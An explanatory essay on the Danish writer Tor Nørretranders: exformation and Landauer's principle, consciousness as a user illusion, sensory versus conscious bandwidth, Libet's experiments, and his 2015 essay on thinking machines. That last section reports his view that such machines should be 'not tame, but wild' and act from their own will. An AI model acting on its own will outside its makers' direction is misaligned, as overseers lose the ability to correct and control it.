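# Tor Nørretranders on consciousness and thinking machines

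## Who is Tor Nørretranders, and how do they connect information with meaning?

Tor Nørretranders (born in Copenhagen in 1955) is a Danish science writer and lecturer, best known for *The User Illusion* (published in Danish in 1991 and in English in 1998), a book about how little of what a person takes in and does reaches consciousness. *Bio*, a page on Nørretranders's website, lists a 1982 degree from Roskilde University in the philosophy and sociology of science, years of science reporting for Danish newspapers and television, and an adjunct professorship at Copenhagen Business School from 2003. In the podcast interview *Transcript of EP 241*, Jim Rutt, host of The Jim Rutt Show, credits Nørretranders with more than 30 books, few of them translated into English.

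Nørretranders also wrote regularly for Edge.org, the website of the literary agent John Brockman. Every year for twenty years, Brockman asked a large group of scientists and writers one question, the Edge Annual Question, and published their answers. Edge (2018) lists him among the contributors to the last round. Nørretranders's earlier answers include "Depth" (2011), on what lies behind a short message, and "Love" (2015), on machines that think.

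*The User Illusion* opens with physics. In the interview with Rutt, Nørretranders traces the book to an article that Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published in *Nature* in the late 1980s. Landauer argued, against common sense, that moving information from one place to another doesn't have to dissipate energy, but getting rid of it always does. This led Nørretranders to the idea that the meaning of a message lies largely in what the speaker discarded before speaking. Whether the physics supports that idea depends on exactly what Landauer's result establishes.

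### Bits, a demon and the price of forgetting

A bit is the answer to one question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a fair coin came up heads. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, or three bits, and picking one of N takes log₂ N bits. This definition doesn't depend on what the options are about. *Hyperincursive Cogitata and Incursive Cogitantes* (2011) quotes Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, as saying at the outset that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." An engineer designing a telephone line needs to know how many different messages it must carry, but not what they mean.

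The link between bits and heat comes from a puzzle that the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell described in an 1867 letter. A box of gas has two chambers at the same temperature, with a small frictionless door between them. As in any gas, some molecules move faster than others. A tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, watches them. It opens the door when a fast molecule approaches from the left or a slow one from the right, and otherwise keeps it shut. After a while the right chamber is hot and the left one cold, although nobody has done any work on the gas. An engine could run on the temperature difference, and the demon could start again. This contradicts the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy (roughly, disorder) of a closed system never falls.

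A mechanical flap cannot take the demon's place. In *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025) recount Marian Smoluchowski's argument that a flap that small would itself jitter with heat and let molecules through in both directions. Sorting the molecules therefore seems to require a being that knows something about them.

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard cut the puzzle down to one molecule, which makes it possible to work out what the knowledge is worth:

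1. A box of volume V, at temperature T, holds a single molecule. The demon finds out whether it is in the left or the right half, which is one bit.
2. The demon slides in a partition and attaches a weight to it, on the side where the molecule is.
3. The molecule bounces against the partition and drives it to the far end of the box, which lifts the weight. The surroundings supply the energy as heat.

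A gas of one molecule has a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy per molecule. As the gas expands from V/2 to V, it does kT ln 2 of work, found by adding up pressure times change in volume. The demon has used one bit of information to get that much energy, apparently without expending any.

Szilard suspected that the hidden cost lay in measuring and recording, and Léon Brillouin later argued that it lay in acquiring the information. Landauer found it elsewhere in 1961, while asking how much heat a computer must give off. Picture a memory made of a particle that sits in one of two hollows, the left one standing for 0 and the right one for 1. If the particle is known to be in the right hollow, a push over the hump and a matching brake on the other side will bring it to 0 with no net loss of energy. To reset a bit whose value is unknown, a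 single procedure has to work from either hollow. No frictionless procedure can do that, because run backwards it would have to carry a particle from one starting point to two different ends. The reset therefore has to push something out into the surroundings. The entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2, that of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, and at temperature T this means a release of heat:

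Q ≥ kT ln 2 for each erased bit.

This is Landauer's principle. Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, applied it to the demon in 1982. He showed that the demon can in principle measure the molecule and store the result without using energy (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*). But its memory is then full, and it must clear the bit before it can run the cycle again. Clearing the bit takes at least as much energy as the molecule yielded, kT ln 2, so the demon has no net gain and the second law holds.

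At room temperature (about 300 kelvin), the formula gives 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that modern computers use about a billion times more. In the interview, Nørretranders overstates the energy required for erasure when he describes it as very expensive. The amount is tiny and matters only because nobody can reduce it to zero.

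Experiments have confirmed the bound. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues describe the first, published by Antoine Bérut and colleagues in 2012. Bérut's team used a one-bit memory made of a glass bead about two thousandths of a millimetre across, held by a laser in one of two neighbouring traps. To erase it, they lowered the barrier between the traps from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT, tilted the arrangement so that the bead ended up on the chosen side wherever it had started, and raised the barrier again. The slower they did this, the closer the average heat came to kT ln 2. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites later tests with a feedback trap (2014) and with nanomagnetic memory bits (2016). A few researchers have reported violations, which De Oliveira Junior and colleagues attribute to set-ups in which the memory and its surroundings were correlated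 at the start, a case that the principle excludes.

### What the speaker leaves out

Nørretranders's own contribution concerns meaning, which Shannon did not address. *SCIENCE*, an extract from *The User Illusion* printed in the *Independent* (Nørretranders, 1998), defines his key term, "exformation", as "explicitly discarded information". Exformation is what a speaker had in mind and left out but still refers to, and the listener has to rebuild it.

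The standard illustration is a story about Victor Hugo. In 1862, after the publication of *Les Misérables*, Hugo goes on holiday and wants to know how the book is selling, so he sends his publisher a letter that reads "?". The publisher answers "!". The exchange contains very few bits, but the question mark stood for Hugo's worries and the reply stood for the sales figures and reviews. Each correspondent could understand the other's sign because both were thinking about the same book.

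The exchange probably never took place, and seems to be an old joke that was later told about Hugo. Nørretranders's stated source is the *Guinness Book of Records*. In a 2013 discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, John Baker cited the Hugo version from an 1892 book of literary curiosities, published thirty years after *Les Misérables*, and assumed that it was not factual. Baker had also found an 1854 joke about a merchant who writes "?" to an agent in London and gets "0" back, meaning no news. O'Toole (2013), in *? !*, then produced a version from a Massachusetts newspaper of August 1851, eleven years before the novel. The details of the Hugo story also vary, as they do in legends. Nørretranders has Hugo on holiday, while in the newspaper item *Laconic Letters*, from the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Hugo is in the Channel Islands and too busy to write more than a postcard.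 A reader's comment under Language Hat's *The Greatest Book Deal Ever* makes it a telegram and calls the tale probably apocryphal.

The story still works as an illustration, and the 1851 version may even be the better one. The newspaper had to explain beside each sign that "?" meant "is there any news?" and "0" meant "none". Its readers had not been waiting for news from that correspondent, so the signs alone meant nothing to them.

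Single words work the same way. A writer who uses the word "horse" has seen horses, read about them and perhaps bet on them. Nørretranders argues that the writer can be fairly sure the word will call up the same things in a reader if it appears in a passage on the history of racing, but not if it appears alone. The reader receives only the word and supplies the rest from memory, using the surrounding text as a guide to which memories are relevant. Nørretranders suggests that small children want the same story again and again because they are practising this reconstruction, with help from an adult who supplies more than the text does.

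### The essay "Depth"

In 2011 Brockman asked which scientific concept would most improve everybody's thinking. Nørretranders answered with *Depth*, which sets exformation among ideas from the science of complex systems. A crystal is orderly and takes little information to describe, while a heap of litter is messy and takes a lot. Living creatures, thoughts and conversations fall somewhere between the two, so the number of bits needed to describe something does not distinguish them. Nørretranders proposes distinguishing them by their depth, which is the amount of information that went into making them and is no longer there.

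The essay's main example is the "yes" at a wedding. Nørretranders counts it as one bit, with years of talk and shared life behind it. One bit is a generous count, since it assumes a guest who thought "no" was just as likely. A guest who put the chance of "yes" at 99% learns only about 0.015 bits from hearing it. The smaller figure strengthens Nørretranders's case, because the word matters to everyone in the room even though they learn almost nothing unexpected from it.

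Arithmetic is a second example, and here we can count the discarded information. The result of 2 + 2 = 4 contains less information than the problem, because 3 + 1 also gives 4. With whole numbers from 0 up, five ordered pairs add to 4: 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 2 + 2, 3 + 1 and 4 + 0. If all five are equally likely, somebody who sees only the 4 is missing log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A machine that overwrites the two numbers with their sum must then release at least kT ln 5 of heat, about 7 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Both figures depend on how likely each pair is, so a machine that only ever adds 2 and 2 discards nothing. A machine that keeps the two numbers alongside the sum need not release this heat.

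Most of the rest of the essay is about bluff. A considered "yes" sounds the same as a thoughtless one, so people look for evidence of the thought behind it. Nørretranders compares this with the peacock, whose long tail makes it harder to escape predators, so a bird that survives with one must be strong. In 1899, the sociologist Thorstein Veblen described how rich people similarly prove their wealth by wasting money in ways that poorer people cannot afford. Nørretranders applies the same test to abstract words, because some are shorthand for a great deal of digested material and others serve only to impress.

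"Depth" briefly mentions two technical measures that differ from exformation. Bennett's logical depth is the time a computer takes to produce an object from the shortest program that can produce it, or from one nearly as short. The first billion digits of π have some logical depth, because a short program can generate them but has to run for a long time. A string of coin tosses has hardly any, because the shortest program simply contains the string and prints it. Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels's thermodynamic depth measures how much information was involved in the physical history that produced a thing.

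By Bennett's measure, logical depth, the wedding "yes" is about as shallow as an object can be, because a trivial program prints the word at once. Logical depth is a property of the string, regardless of who said it, so the years of courtship do not count. Thermodynamic depth comes closer to what Nørretranders wants because it depends on how a thing came about, but it applies equally to a pebble. Exformation needs a speaker who had something in mind and a listener able to rebuild it. The essay groups all of these under one word because they share the notion that "the process behind is more important than the eventual product," but none of the mathematics carries over from one to another.

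### How far the idea reaches

No agreed measure of exformation exists, and Nørretranders does not claim to have one. In the 1998 extract, he concedes that only the context of a message, not its information content, can show how much exformation lies behind it. Exformation can be counted for the sum 2 + 2 because the list of possible inputs is short and known, but nobody can draw up such a list for a bride.

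Nørretranders also admits that the listener may not rebuild what the speaker left out. Someone who writes the word "Christmas" cannot be certain what it will call up, and the reader cannot know how much thought, if any, lay behind it. Loet Leydesdorff, a sociologist of science, approached the same gap by adding two levels to Shannon's diagram of a communication channel to make room for meaning. *Towards the Structure and Mechanisms of Complex Systems* (2024) builds on that scheme and reaches a similar result, that a sender and receiver whose codes do not coincide can attach different meanings to the same information. In the interview, Nørretranders uses "exformation" both for what the speaker dropped and for what the listener then called to mind. These may overlap a good deal between old friends and scarcely at all between strangers, but the term by itself does not indicate how much.

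Nørretranders cites research on music for support. The 1998 extract refers to the psychologist David Hargreaves, whose theory holds that the physical information in a piece predicts very little about whether a person will like it, while the information that the person can take out of it predicts a lot. This fits the general picture, but it concerns listeners' preferences and does not measure anything a composer discarded. Designers have also used the word "exformation". Finch (2022), in a magazine for information professionals, reports learning it from the design professor Cassini Nazir, who had made it central to a keynote at the 2021 Information Architecture conference. There it is a reminder to think about what an audience already knows, which is a much more modest use than a theory of meaning.

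The link between heat and meaning is the weakest. Landauer's principle sets the same minimum heat for erasing any bit, whether it belonged to a love letter or to static. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) stresses that this heat comes from the act of erasing, not from a bit sitting undisturbed in memory. In the story, Hugo did not erase the worries about the book, which stayed in his head after he wrote the question mark. Nørretranders himself remarks that Hugo "has not simply forgotten" what the letter left out. A record erased in Landauer's sense is gone, whereas exformation is missing from the message but still present in the speaker. If it were gone from the speaker too, no follow-up question could recover it.

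The account of meaning does not follow from the physics, so someone could accept either one and reject the other. Nørretranders connects the two only by analogy, in that both involve discarding information, which takes work that is not visible in the finished product. *The User Illusion* applies this analogy to the mind, and treats consciousness as what remains after a person has discarded nearly everything the senses took in.

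## Why does Nørretranders call consciousness a user illusion, and does the evidence support it?

The phrase "user illusion" comes from computing. Alan Kay, who worked in the 1970s at Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that developed much of the graphical desktop, used it for the picture of a computer that the screen gives its user. In a 1990 essay, Kay described it as a simplified myth that people build to explain what the system is doing and to guess what to do next. When someone drags a letter into a folder, the screen shows a sheet of paper going into a folder, but the computer only changes a few entries in an index and usually leaves the letter's data where they were.

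In the interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Nørretranders contrasts the desktop with the early IBM personal computer, which listed its programs and processes as an engineer might. He grants that the list was also an illusion, since underneath there were only zeros and ones, but it was not designed to help the user. The desktop's designers gave up describing the machine to help the person using it. By analogy, consciousness gives a person a picture of the world that is good enough to act on. Natural selection favored pictures that helped animals survive, and accuracy mattered only so far as it contributed to survival.

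In the interview, Nørretranders defines consciousness first as a person's immediate experience of the world and then as being aware that one is aware. Rutt objects that the second is self-consciousness, which dogs probably lack although they have experiences. Evidence that people do a great deal without reflecting on it therefore doesn't show that they do it without experience. Nørretranders, for example, kept goal as a boy and recalls being in mid-air before realising that anyone had shot. If he had some experience of the ball as he leapt, he was conscious in the first sense but not the second. The psychologist Julian Jaynes, on whom *The User Illusion* draws, argued that until roughly Homer's time people had no inner space for making decisions and heard the voices of gods instead. His claim is only about consciousness in the second sense.

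### Eleven million bits in, sixteen noticed

The main evidence for the analogy is that far less information passes through consciousness than the senses send to the brain. Nørretranders puts the flow from the senses at about 11 million bits per second and the flow through consciousness at about 16 bits per second. The ratio is 687,500 to 1, which he rounds up to a million to 1.

The first number comes from German work on the information capacity of the nerves. *The User Illusion* reproduces a diagram by the engineer Karl Küpfmüller, in which a thick line runs from the senses to the brain and a very thin one through consciousness. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, credit Nørretranders with popularising a similar table by the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann. The table lists vision at 10 million bits per second, touch at 1 million, hearing and smell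 at 100,000 each, and taste at 1,000, for a total of about 11.2 million. Zimmermann's maximum for conscious processing was about 40 bits per second, which would bring the ratio down to 280,000.

The second number rests on experiments from the 1950s on how fast people can make distinctions. In the best known, William Hick showed people a set of two to ten lamps and had them press the key that matched the one that lit up. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment with the choices measured in bits and found a steady rate of about 5 bits per second. At that rate, going from four lamps to eight adds one bit to the choice and a fifth of a second to the reaction time.

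The low figure has held up well. Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from almost a century of research in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in final form in *Neuron* in 2025, and put human throughput at about 10 bits per second. For each task, they list the actions that count as different and work out how much uncertainty the person's choices remove each second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist delivers 10 bits per second. A calculation based on the number of keys would give a rate several times higher, but typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

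| Activity | What the estimate counts | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | ten characters a second, at one bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, at one bit each | 28 to 45 |
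| Speaking, across 17 languages | information per syllable times syllables per second | 39 |

Slow finger movements cannot explain these rates, because the cube and card tasks measure only how fast people take in information. Nørretranders's estimate of 16 bits per second is well within the range.

The large number is much less secure, and so is the ratio. Zheng and Meister start with the eye's light-sensitive cone cells. Each can signal up to about 270 bits per second, and an eye has 6 million of them, which makes 1.6 billion bits per second. They round this to a billion and divide by 10 to get a ratio of 100 million, over a hundred times Nørretranders's. Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, reports that the visual signal shrinks at each stage, from 10 billion bits per second at the retina to 1 million in the optic nerve and 10,000 at the input layer of the visual cortex. If 10 bits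 per second reach consciousness, the ratio is a billion measured from the retina and a thousand measured from the cortex. Most of the reduction happens before the signal reaches the cortex, so consciousness can hardly be the cause.

The two numbers also measure different things. The figure for a sensory channel is its capacity, the most information it could carry if its input varied in the best possible way. Zheng and Meister note in an appendix that nerve cells and people rarely run at capacity. For example, a typist copying a manuscript that repeats a single letter conveys almost no information, however fast they type.

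The counting rules also differ. The eye's rate includes every distinguishable change in brightness, while the typist's includes only the choice of letter. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a key slightly harder, blinking, or twitching an unrelated muscle adds nothing to the typist's rate. If the eye were scored the same way, counting only the differences on the page that affect which letter comes next, its rate would also be about 10 bits per second. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the bits are counted, and "a million to one" is not a measured property of the mind. The remaining gap is still large, since people plainly cannot report most of what their eyes register.

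Critics of the *Neuron* article dispute its claim to cover all human behaviour. As Xie and Alanwar report, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which in their view occupies most of the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit and that nobody knows why.

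This objection helps Nørretranders's case. In Küpfmüller's diagram, the line from the brain to the muscles is about as thick as the line from the senses, and only the path through consciousness is thin. The argument of *The User Illusion* depends on this arrangement, in which a person does a great deal and consciously handles little of it. Zheng and Meister give less support to the idea of a rich unconscious life. They argue that even unconscious learning about how the world looks takes in very little information. Kittens that grew up among vertical stripes, for example, had to absorb only about two bits of information about which orientations were common.

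### Can people experience more than they can report?

All the low figures come from what people type, say, press or remember. The philosopher Ned Block argues that such responses miss part of consciousness. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which is the part a person can use in reasoning and report. He holds that phenomenal consciousness contains more than access consciousness.

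The standard evidence is an experiment by George Sperling, which *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes. People glimpse a grid of letters and say they saw all the letters, but can name only three to five. If a signal after the grid has vanished indicates which row to name, they can name most of that row, whichever row it is, so they must have briefly held information about the whole grid.

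In Sperling's grids of twelve letters, people had about nine letters available and could name about four. At between four and five bits a letter, that is about 40 bits available and fewer than 20 reported. If Block is right, the bandwidth of consciousness in a glimpse is perhaps twice what people's reports suggest, but still nowhere near millions of bits. The experiment also doesn't settle whether people experienced the unreported letters or only stored them unconsciously. Zheng and Meister think the sense of a richly detailed scene is mistaken, and call it "subjective inflation". In their account, people believe the edges of their view are sharp and colourful because they find sharpness and colour wherever they point their eyes. According to *From structure to experience*, it is still contested whether experiments can separate experience from access.

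Giulio Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) measures information differently. A person says "light" or "dark" as a screen goes on and off, and a photodiode does the same job by beeping. Both deliver one bit each time. Tononi argues that a person who sees darkness rules out a vast number of other experiences, while the photodiode rules out a single alternative. By this measure, a conscious moment can contain a great deal of information even when the resulting behaviour conveys very little. Nørretranders's 16 bits per second is a rate of conscious choice, and is little help in estimating how much information the experience itself contains.

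### When does a decision become conscious?

The bandwidth figures suggest that consciousness leaves most things out. Nørretranders also argues that consciousness arrives late, drawing on the work of the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. In the 1960s, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had found that a slow change in the brain's electrical activity, the readiness potential, begins a second or so before a voluntary movement. Libet wanted to know when in that interval people become aware of intending to move.

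Libet and three colleagues published the result in the journal *Brain* in 1983. Five people sat with electrodes on the scalp, watching a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. They flexed a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. A single readiness potential is too faint to pick out from the brain's other activity, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time, aligned to the moment the muscle became active.

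When people described their movements as spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, which was about 350 milliseconds after the readiness potential began. When people had done some planning, the potential began about a second before the movement. In a control test, they judged a weak pulse to the skin to have come about 50 milliseconds earlier than it did. Libet therefore thought the urge actually came closer to 150 milliseconds before the movement.

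On The Jim Rutt Show, Nørretranders rounds this to a second of preparation, with the conscious decision halfway through. That combines the longer, planned kind of preparation with an awareness more than twice as early as anyone reported. Half a second does appear in Libet's earlier research, but in a finding about sensation. Brain-surgery patients felt a weak electrical stimulus to the cortex only if it lasted about half a second.

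The rounding affects how much time consciousness has to intervene. Libet believed that consciousness could not start an action but could veto one. It has half a second to do so in the interview's version, but only about 150 milliseconds on Libet's own figures, and the last 50 are too late because the command is already on its way to the muscle. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested the limit by having a computer flash a stop signal when it detected a readiness potential. People could cancel the movement up to about 200 milliseconds before it began. This shows that the readiness potential doesn't commit anyone to moving, though the stop signal came from the computer rather than the person.

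### The I and the Me

Many people concluded from Libet's experiment that free will does not exist. Nørretranders thinks the veto is an inadequate answer, and he distinguishes the I, which is the conscious self, from the Me, which is the whole person, including everything done without awareness. He argues that the I does not have free will, because its decisions are already under way when it becomes aware of them, but that the Me does, because nobody else started the movement. He compares the I to a chief executive who believes that he runs the company while the staff do the work.

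Nørretranders's best examples come from skilled action. He showed professional footballers films of their own matches and asked whether they had been aware of what they were doing. The players, including Michael Laudrup, who was famous for his inventiveness, said that it had just happened. Self-observation can also spoil a skill. Fluent speakers begin to stammer when they hear their own voice played back with a short delay, though many people who stammer speak more easily with the same delay.

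These cases make it plausible that people can act intelligently without conscious commentary, but they don't show that the I plays no part. Laudrup presumably chose to train, and years of conscious correction went into what he later did without thinking. The Me is also so broad that it includes sneezes, tics and sleepwalking, which start inside the person too but which nobody counts as free. To say that the Me has free will, Nørretranders needs a way to distinguish its decisions from things that merely happen in it. The usual test is whether the person would endorse them on reflection, and that reflection involves the I.

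Rutt also raises the biologist Robert Sapolsky's argument that earlier causes fix everything people do. Nørretranders answers that even with complete knowledge of the laws of nature, nobody could calculate what a person will do next, because the computation is far too large. This shows that people are unpredictable, as the weather is, which a determinist can accept.

### What if the brain had not decided yet?

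Libet and Nørretranders both treat the start of the readiness potential as the start of a decision. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed another explanation. Suppose that a quantity x in the brain triggers a movement on reaching a threshold, and that in each short interval Δt it changes by

(u − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here u is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, k is the rate at which x leaks away, and ξ is a random number scaled by c. The push and the leak balance at x = u/k. If the threshold lies a little above that level, x hovers below it until a chance run of upward steps carries it over.

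Lining up many such crossings and averaging backwards from them, as Libet did, produces a curve that climbs slowly towards the threshold and looks like a readiness potential. The curve must climb because the average includes only stretches that ended in a crossing. River levels averaged over the days before floods would rise steadily for the same reason, so the rise in a readiness potential doesn't by itself show that a decision had been made when the rise began.

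Schurger's team tested this by playing a click at random times and asking people to move as soon as they heard it. By chance, x should sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, making the response quick. The fastest responses did follow a slow electrical drift like the readiness potential, although nobody could have been preparing for an unexpected click.

On this account, the decision happens when x crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and close to when people report the urge. This largely removes the 350 milliseconds in which the Me had supposedly decided and the I did not yet know. But it gives the I little more control, because random fluctuation strongly influences when x crosses the threshold and nobody consciously chooses that moment.

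In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from single nerve cells in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the brain. Using 256 cells, they predicted a coming decision with over 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patients reported making it, which at first seemed to support Libet. But in 2024 Jake Gavenas and colleagues showed that a simulated network of nerve cells produces similar slow rises in activity from its own random firing, so an early rise can help predict a movement without being a decision to make it.

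Libet's volunteers also had nothing at stake in deciding when to move. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) had people choose between two charities. In some trials the choice determined which one received a $1,000 donation, and in others both got the same amount whatever the person chose. The readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference but was largely absent before those that did. Libet's result may therefore not extend to decisions that matter, where people most want to know whether they are free.

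### Whose illusion is it?

Unlike a computer, the brain has no user sitting outside it, looking at consciousness. In Nørretranders's account, the I seems to be both the viewer and part of the picture. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who independently used the phrase "user illusion" in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), started from this problem. For Dennett, there is no inner viewer. The users include other people, who deal with someone's brain through a simplified idea of that person's mind, and the brain applies the same kind of simplification to itself. In 2017 Dennett added that human consciousness is largely a product of culture, whereas Nørretranders stresses what helps an animal survive. Dennett also denied that any private quality of experience is left over once science has explained what people do and say. Nørretranders, who begins from immediate experience, makes no such denial.

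Whether "illusion" is the right word depends on what the picture makes people believe. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, argues that the brain's internal models are never fully accurate, so any workable theory of consciousness needs some element of illusion. By that standard every map is also an illusion, and the word no longer distinguishes consciousness from other summaries. It fits better where people hold a definite false belief, such as the belief that they see colour and detail all the way to the edge of their view. Most of the discarding that Nørretranders describes is omission, like leaving the trees off a road map, which deceives nobody. The philosophers Agustín Vicente and Marta Jorba (2018) argue against Dennett that people who talk silently to themselves generally know what they are thinking.

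Rutt came across the book around 2004, when he was a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems. Nobody there had heard of the book, although it mentions the institute several times. Nørretranders says that Libet was very fond of the distinction between the I and the Me. The education researcher Dylan Wiliam used the book's contrast between 11 million bits and about 50 to argue that schools overrate conscious processing, and he also adopted the half-second delay.

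Other readers complained that counting bits misses the depth of the human mind. Nørretranders replies that someone who cares about furniture design still needs to know the size and weight of a table. The reply is partly fair, since people can both measure a thing and appreciate it. But a table weighs the same whatever its use, while the figure of 10 bits per second for a typist depends on a decision to count letters and ignore everything else the typist sees, feels and does.

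## What did Nørretranders say in 2015 about machines that think?

Brockman's website published 186 answers to his 2015 question, "What do you think about machines that think?" In the introduction (Edge, 2015), he quotes Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He also asks whether such machines might have feelings or expect civil rights, and whether they and people would include each other in their circles of empathy. In *Love*, Nørretranders (2015) addressed the question about empathy but not Hawking's warning. On his own website, in *Thinking about thinking machines*, he says in summary that we should show the machines some love so that they can learn the way mammals do.

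### The argument of "Love"

The essay begins with the Moon landings. People expected the Apollo programme to open an age of space travel, but Nørretranders thinks its more important result was the picture of the Earth rising over the Moon, which became a symbol of ecology and fragility. He expects the makers of thinking machines to be similarly surprised, by learning how people think.

He argues that people are currently wrong about this. When a child is in danger, an adult acts first and thinks about it consciously afterwards, because most human thinking is unconscious. Economists make a related mistake when they describe people as selfish calculators. According to Nørretranders, experiments show that people who act at once are cooperative and turn selfish only after some seconds of thought. But people play coldly against a computer because they imagine it to be as cold as the economists'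 selfish calculator. He says the difference between playing against a person and a machine can be measured in hormones and the brain's blood flow.

The second half of the essay is about upbringing. The roboticist Hans Moravec had ranked living things and machines by how much information they can store and process. Nørretranders puts viruses, worms and computers at the bottom of this scale, and whales, elephants and human beings, all of them mammals, at the top. A young mammal starts life without a full program and learns by trial and error, for example by banging its head on a table until it learns not to. It can explore because older mammals nurse it and look after it when it gets hurt. Nørretranders concludes that machines that think will need love too, and that making them will be "more like a kindergarten than a hi-tech lab".

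Nørretranders said that the makers of thinking machines will also have to let them do strange things and act from their own will, "not tame, but wild". He considers something that thinks on its own to be a creature, no longer a machine. He said it will be "illogical, intuitive and benevolent", and that people will wonder why until they recognise their own image in it.

He never says that thinking machines will be conscious, and his earlier account of free will doesn't require them to be. In *The User Illusion*, the Me acts freely when an action starts within the whole person, whether or not the person is aware of it. By that standard, a machine could have a will of its own without having any experiences.

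The step from mammals to love is open to doubt. Octopuses explore and learn from their mistakes without parental care, since their mothers die around the time the eggs hatch. Parental care is one way to keep a learner alive through its errors, but the makers of a computer program can instead let it fail in a simulation and start again from a saved copy.

### Do people cooperate before they think?

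The claim about quick cooperation matches a much-cited article that David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published in *Nature* in 2012. In their game, four people each get $4 and may put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenters double and split equally. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with $8. But each dollar given returns only 50 cents to the giver, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least that long. In a laboratory experiment with students, the hurried players gave 15.31 percentage points more of their money than those who had to wait.

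That figure excludes the participants who missed the time limit, about half of the total. Quick deciders tend to be more generous anyway, so dropping slow deciders from the hurried group but keeping them in the waiting group makes hurry look like a cause of generosity, even if the time limit had no effect on anyone's decision. With everyone included, the gap falls to 8.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.84 to 19).

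Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Among all participants, hurried players gave 0.37 points less than those who waited. Among only those who kept to the time limits, hurried players gave 10.37 points more, a difference that selectively dropping participants would produce. Because 65.9% of the hurried group missed the deadline, any real effect would have been diluted. Across the wider literature, though, experiments in which more people complied did not find larger effects.

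Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies found a positive link between intuition and cooperation, but time pressure raised cooperation by only 1.3 points when all participants were included. A larger meta-analysis of 82 experiments, with 29,315 people, found that encouraging intuition by any method raised cooperation by an average of 2.19 points. Most of that gain comes from six experiments that told people to trust emotion over reason, an instruction from which participants may also guess the answer the experimenter wants. Without those six, the gain is about 1 point and not statistically significant. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, found the reverse under extreme time pressure, when people tended to react egoistically. They suggest that cooperation takes a small amount of thought.

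The finding Nørretranders repeated in 2015 was respectable at the time, but it has not held up. In the replication, people were about as generous after waiting as they were in a hurry. His broader complaint about economists is better supported. Average contributions ranged from 44% to 86% of the money across the laboratories, whereas people calculating only their own gain would have given nothing, whether they waited or hurried.

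### Playing against a machine

The claim that people are colder to machines has more support. *The Prisoner's Dilemma paradigm provides a neurobiological framework* reports a brain-scanning experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game where each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They cooperated about 46% of the time with partners presented as human and 34% with computers. The remark about blood flow also has a basis. The review *How social cognition can inform social decision making* reports that an unfair offer from a person activates the anterior insula, a region deep in the brain's folds, more strongly than the same offer from a computer.

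The gap persists with language models, though it is modest. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 56% of the time when the other person decided and 49% when ChatGPT did. In a trust game, the share who trusted the other player fell from 74% to 62% when ChatGPT decided. A real person still received the other player's winnings, so the lower trust and cooperation cost that person money. When players couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to be using ChatGPT.

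Not everyone treats machines coldly, either. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese cooperated equally with both.

Nørretranders's explanation, that people believe machines are selfish and treat them accordingly, is only partly right. Dvorak and colleagues found that people rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. But people may also expect a machine to behave well, as the title of *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) indicates, and take advantage of that.

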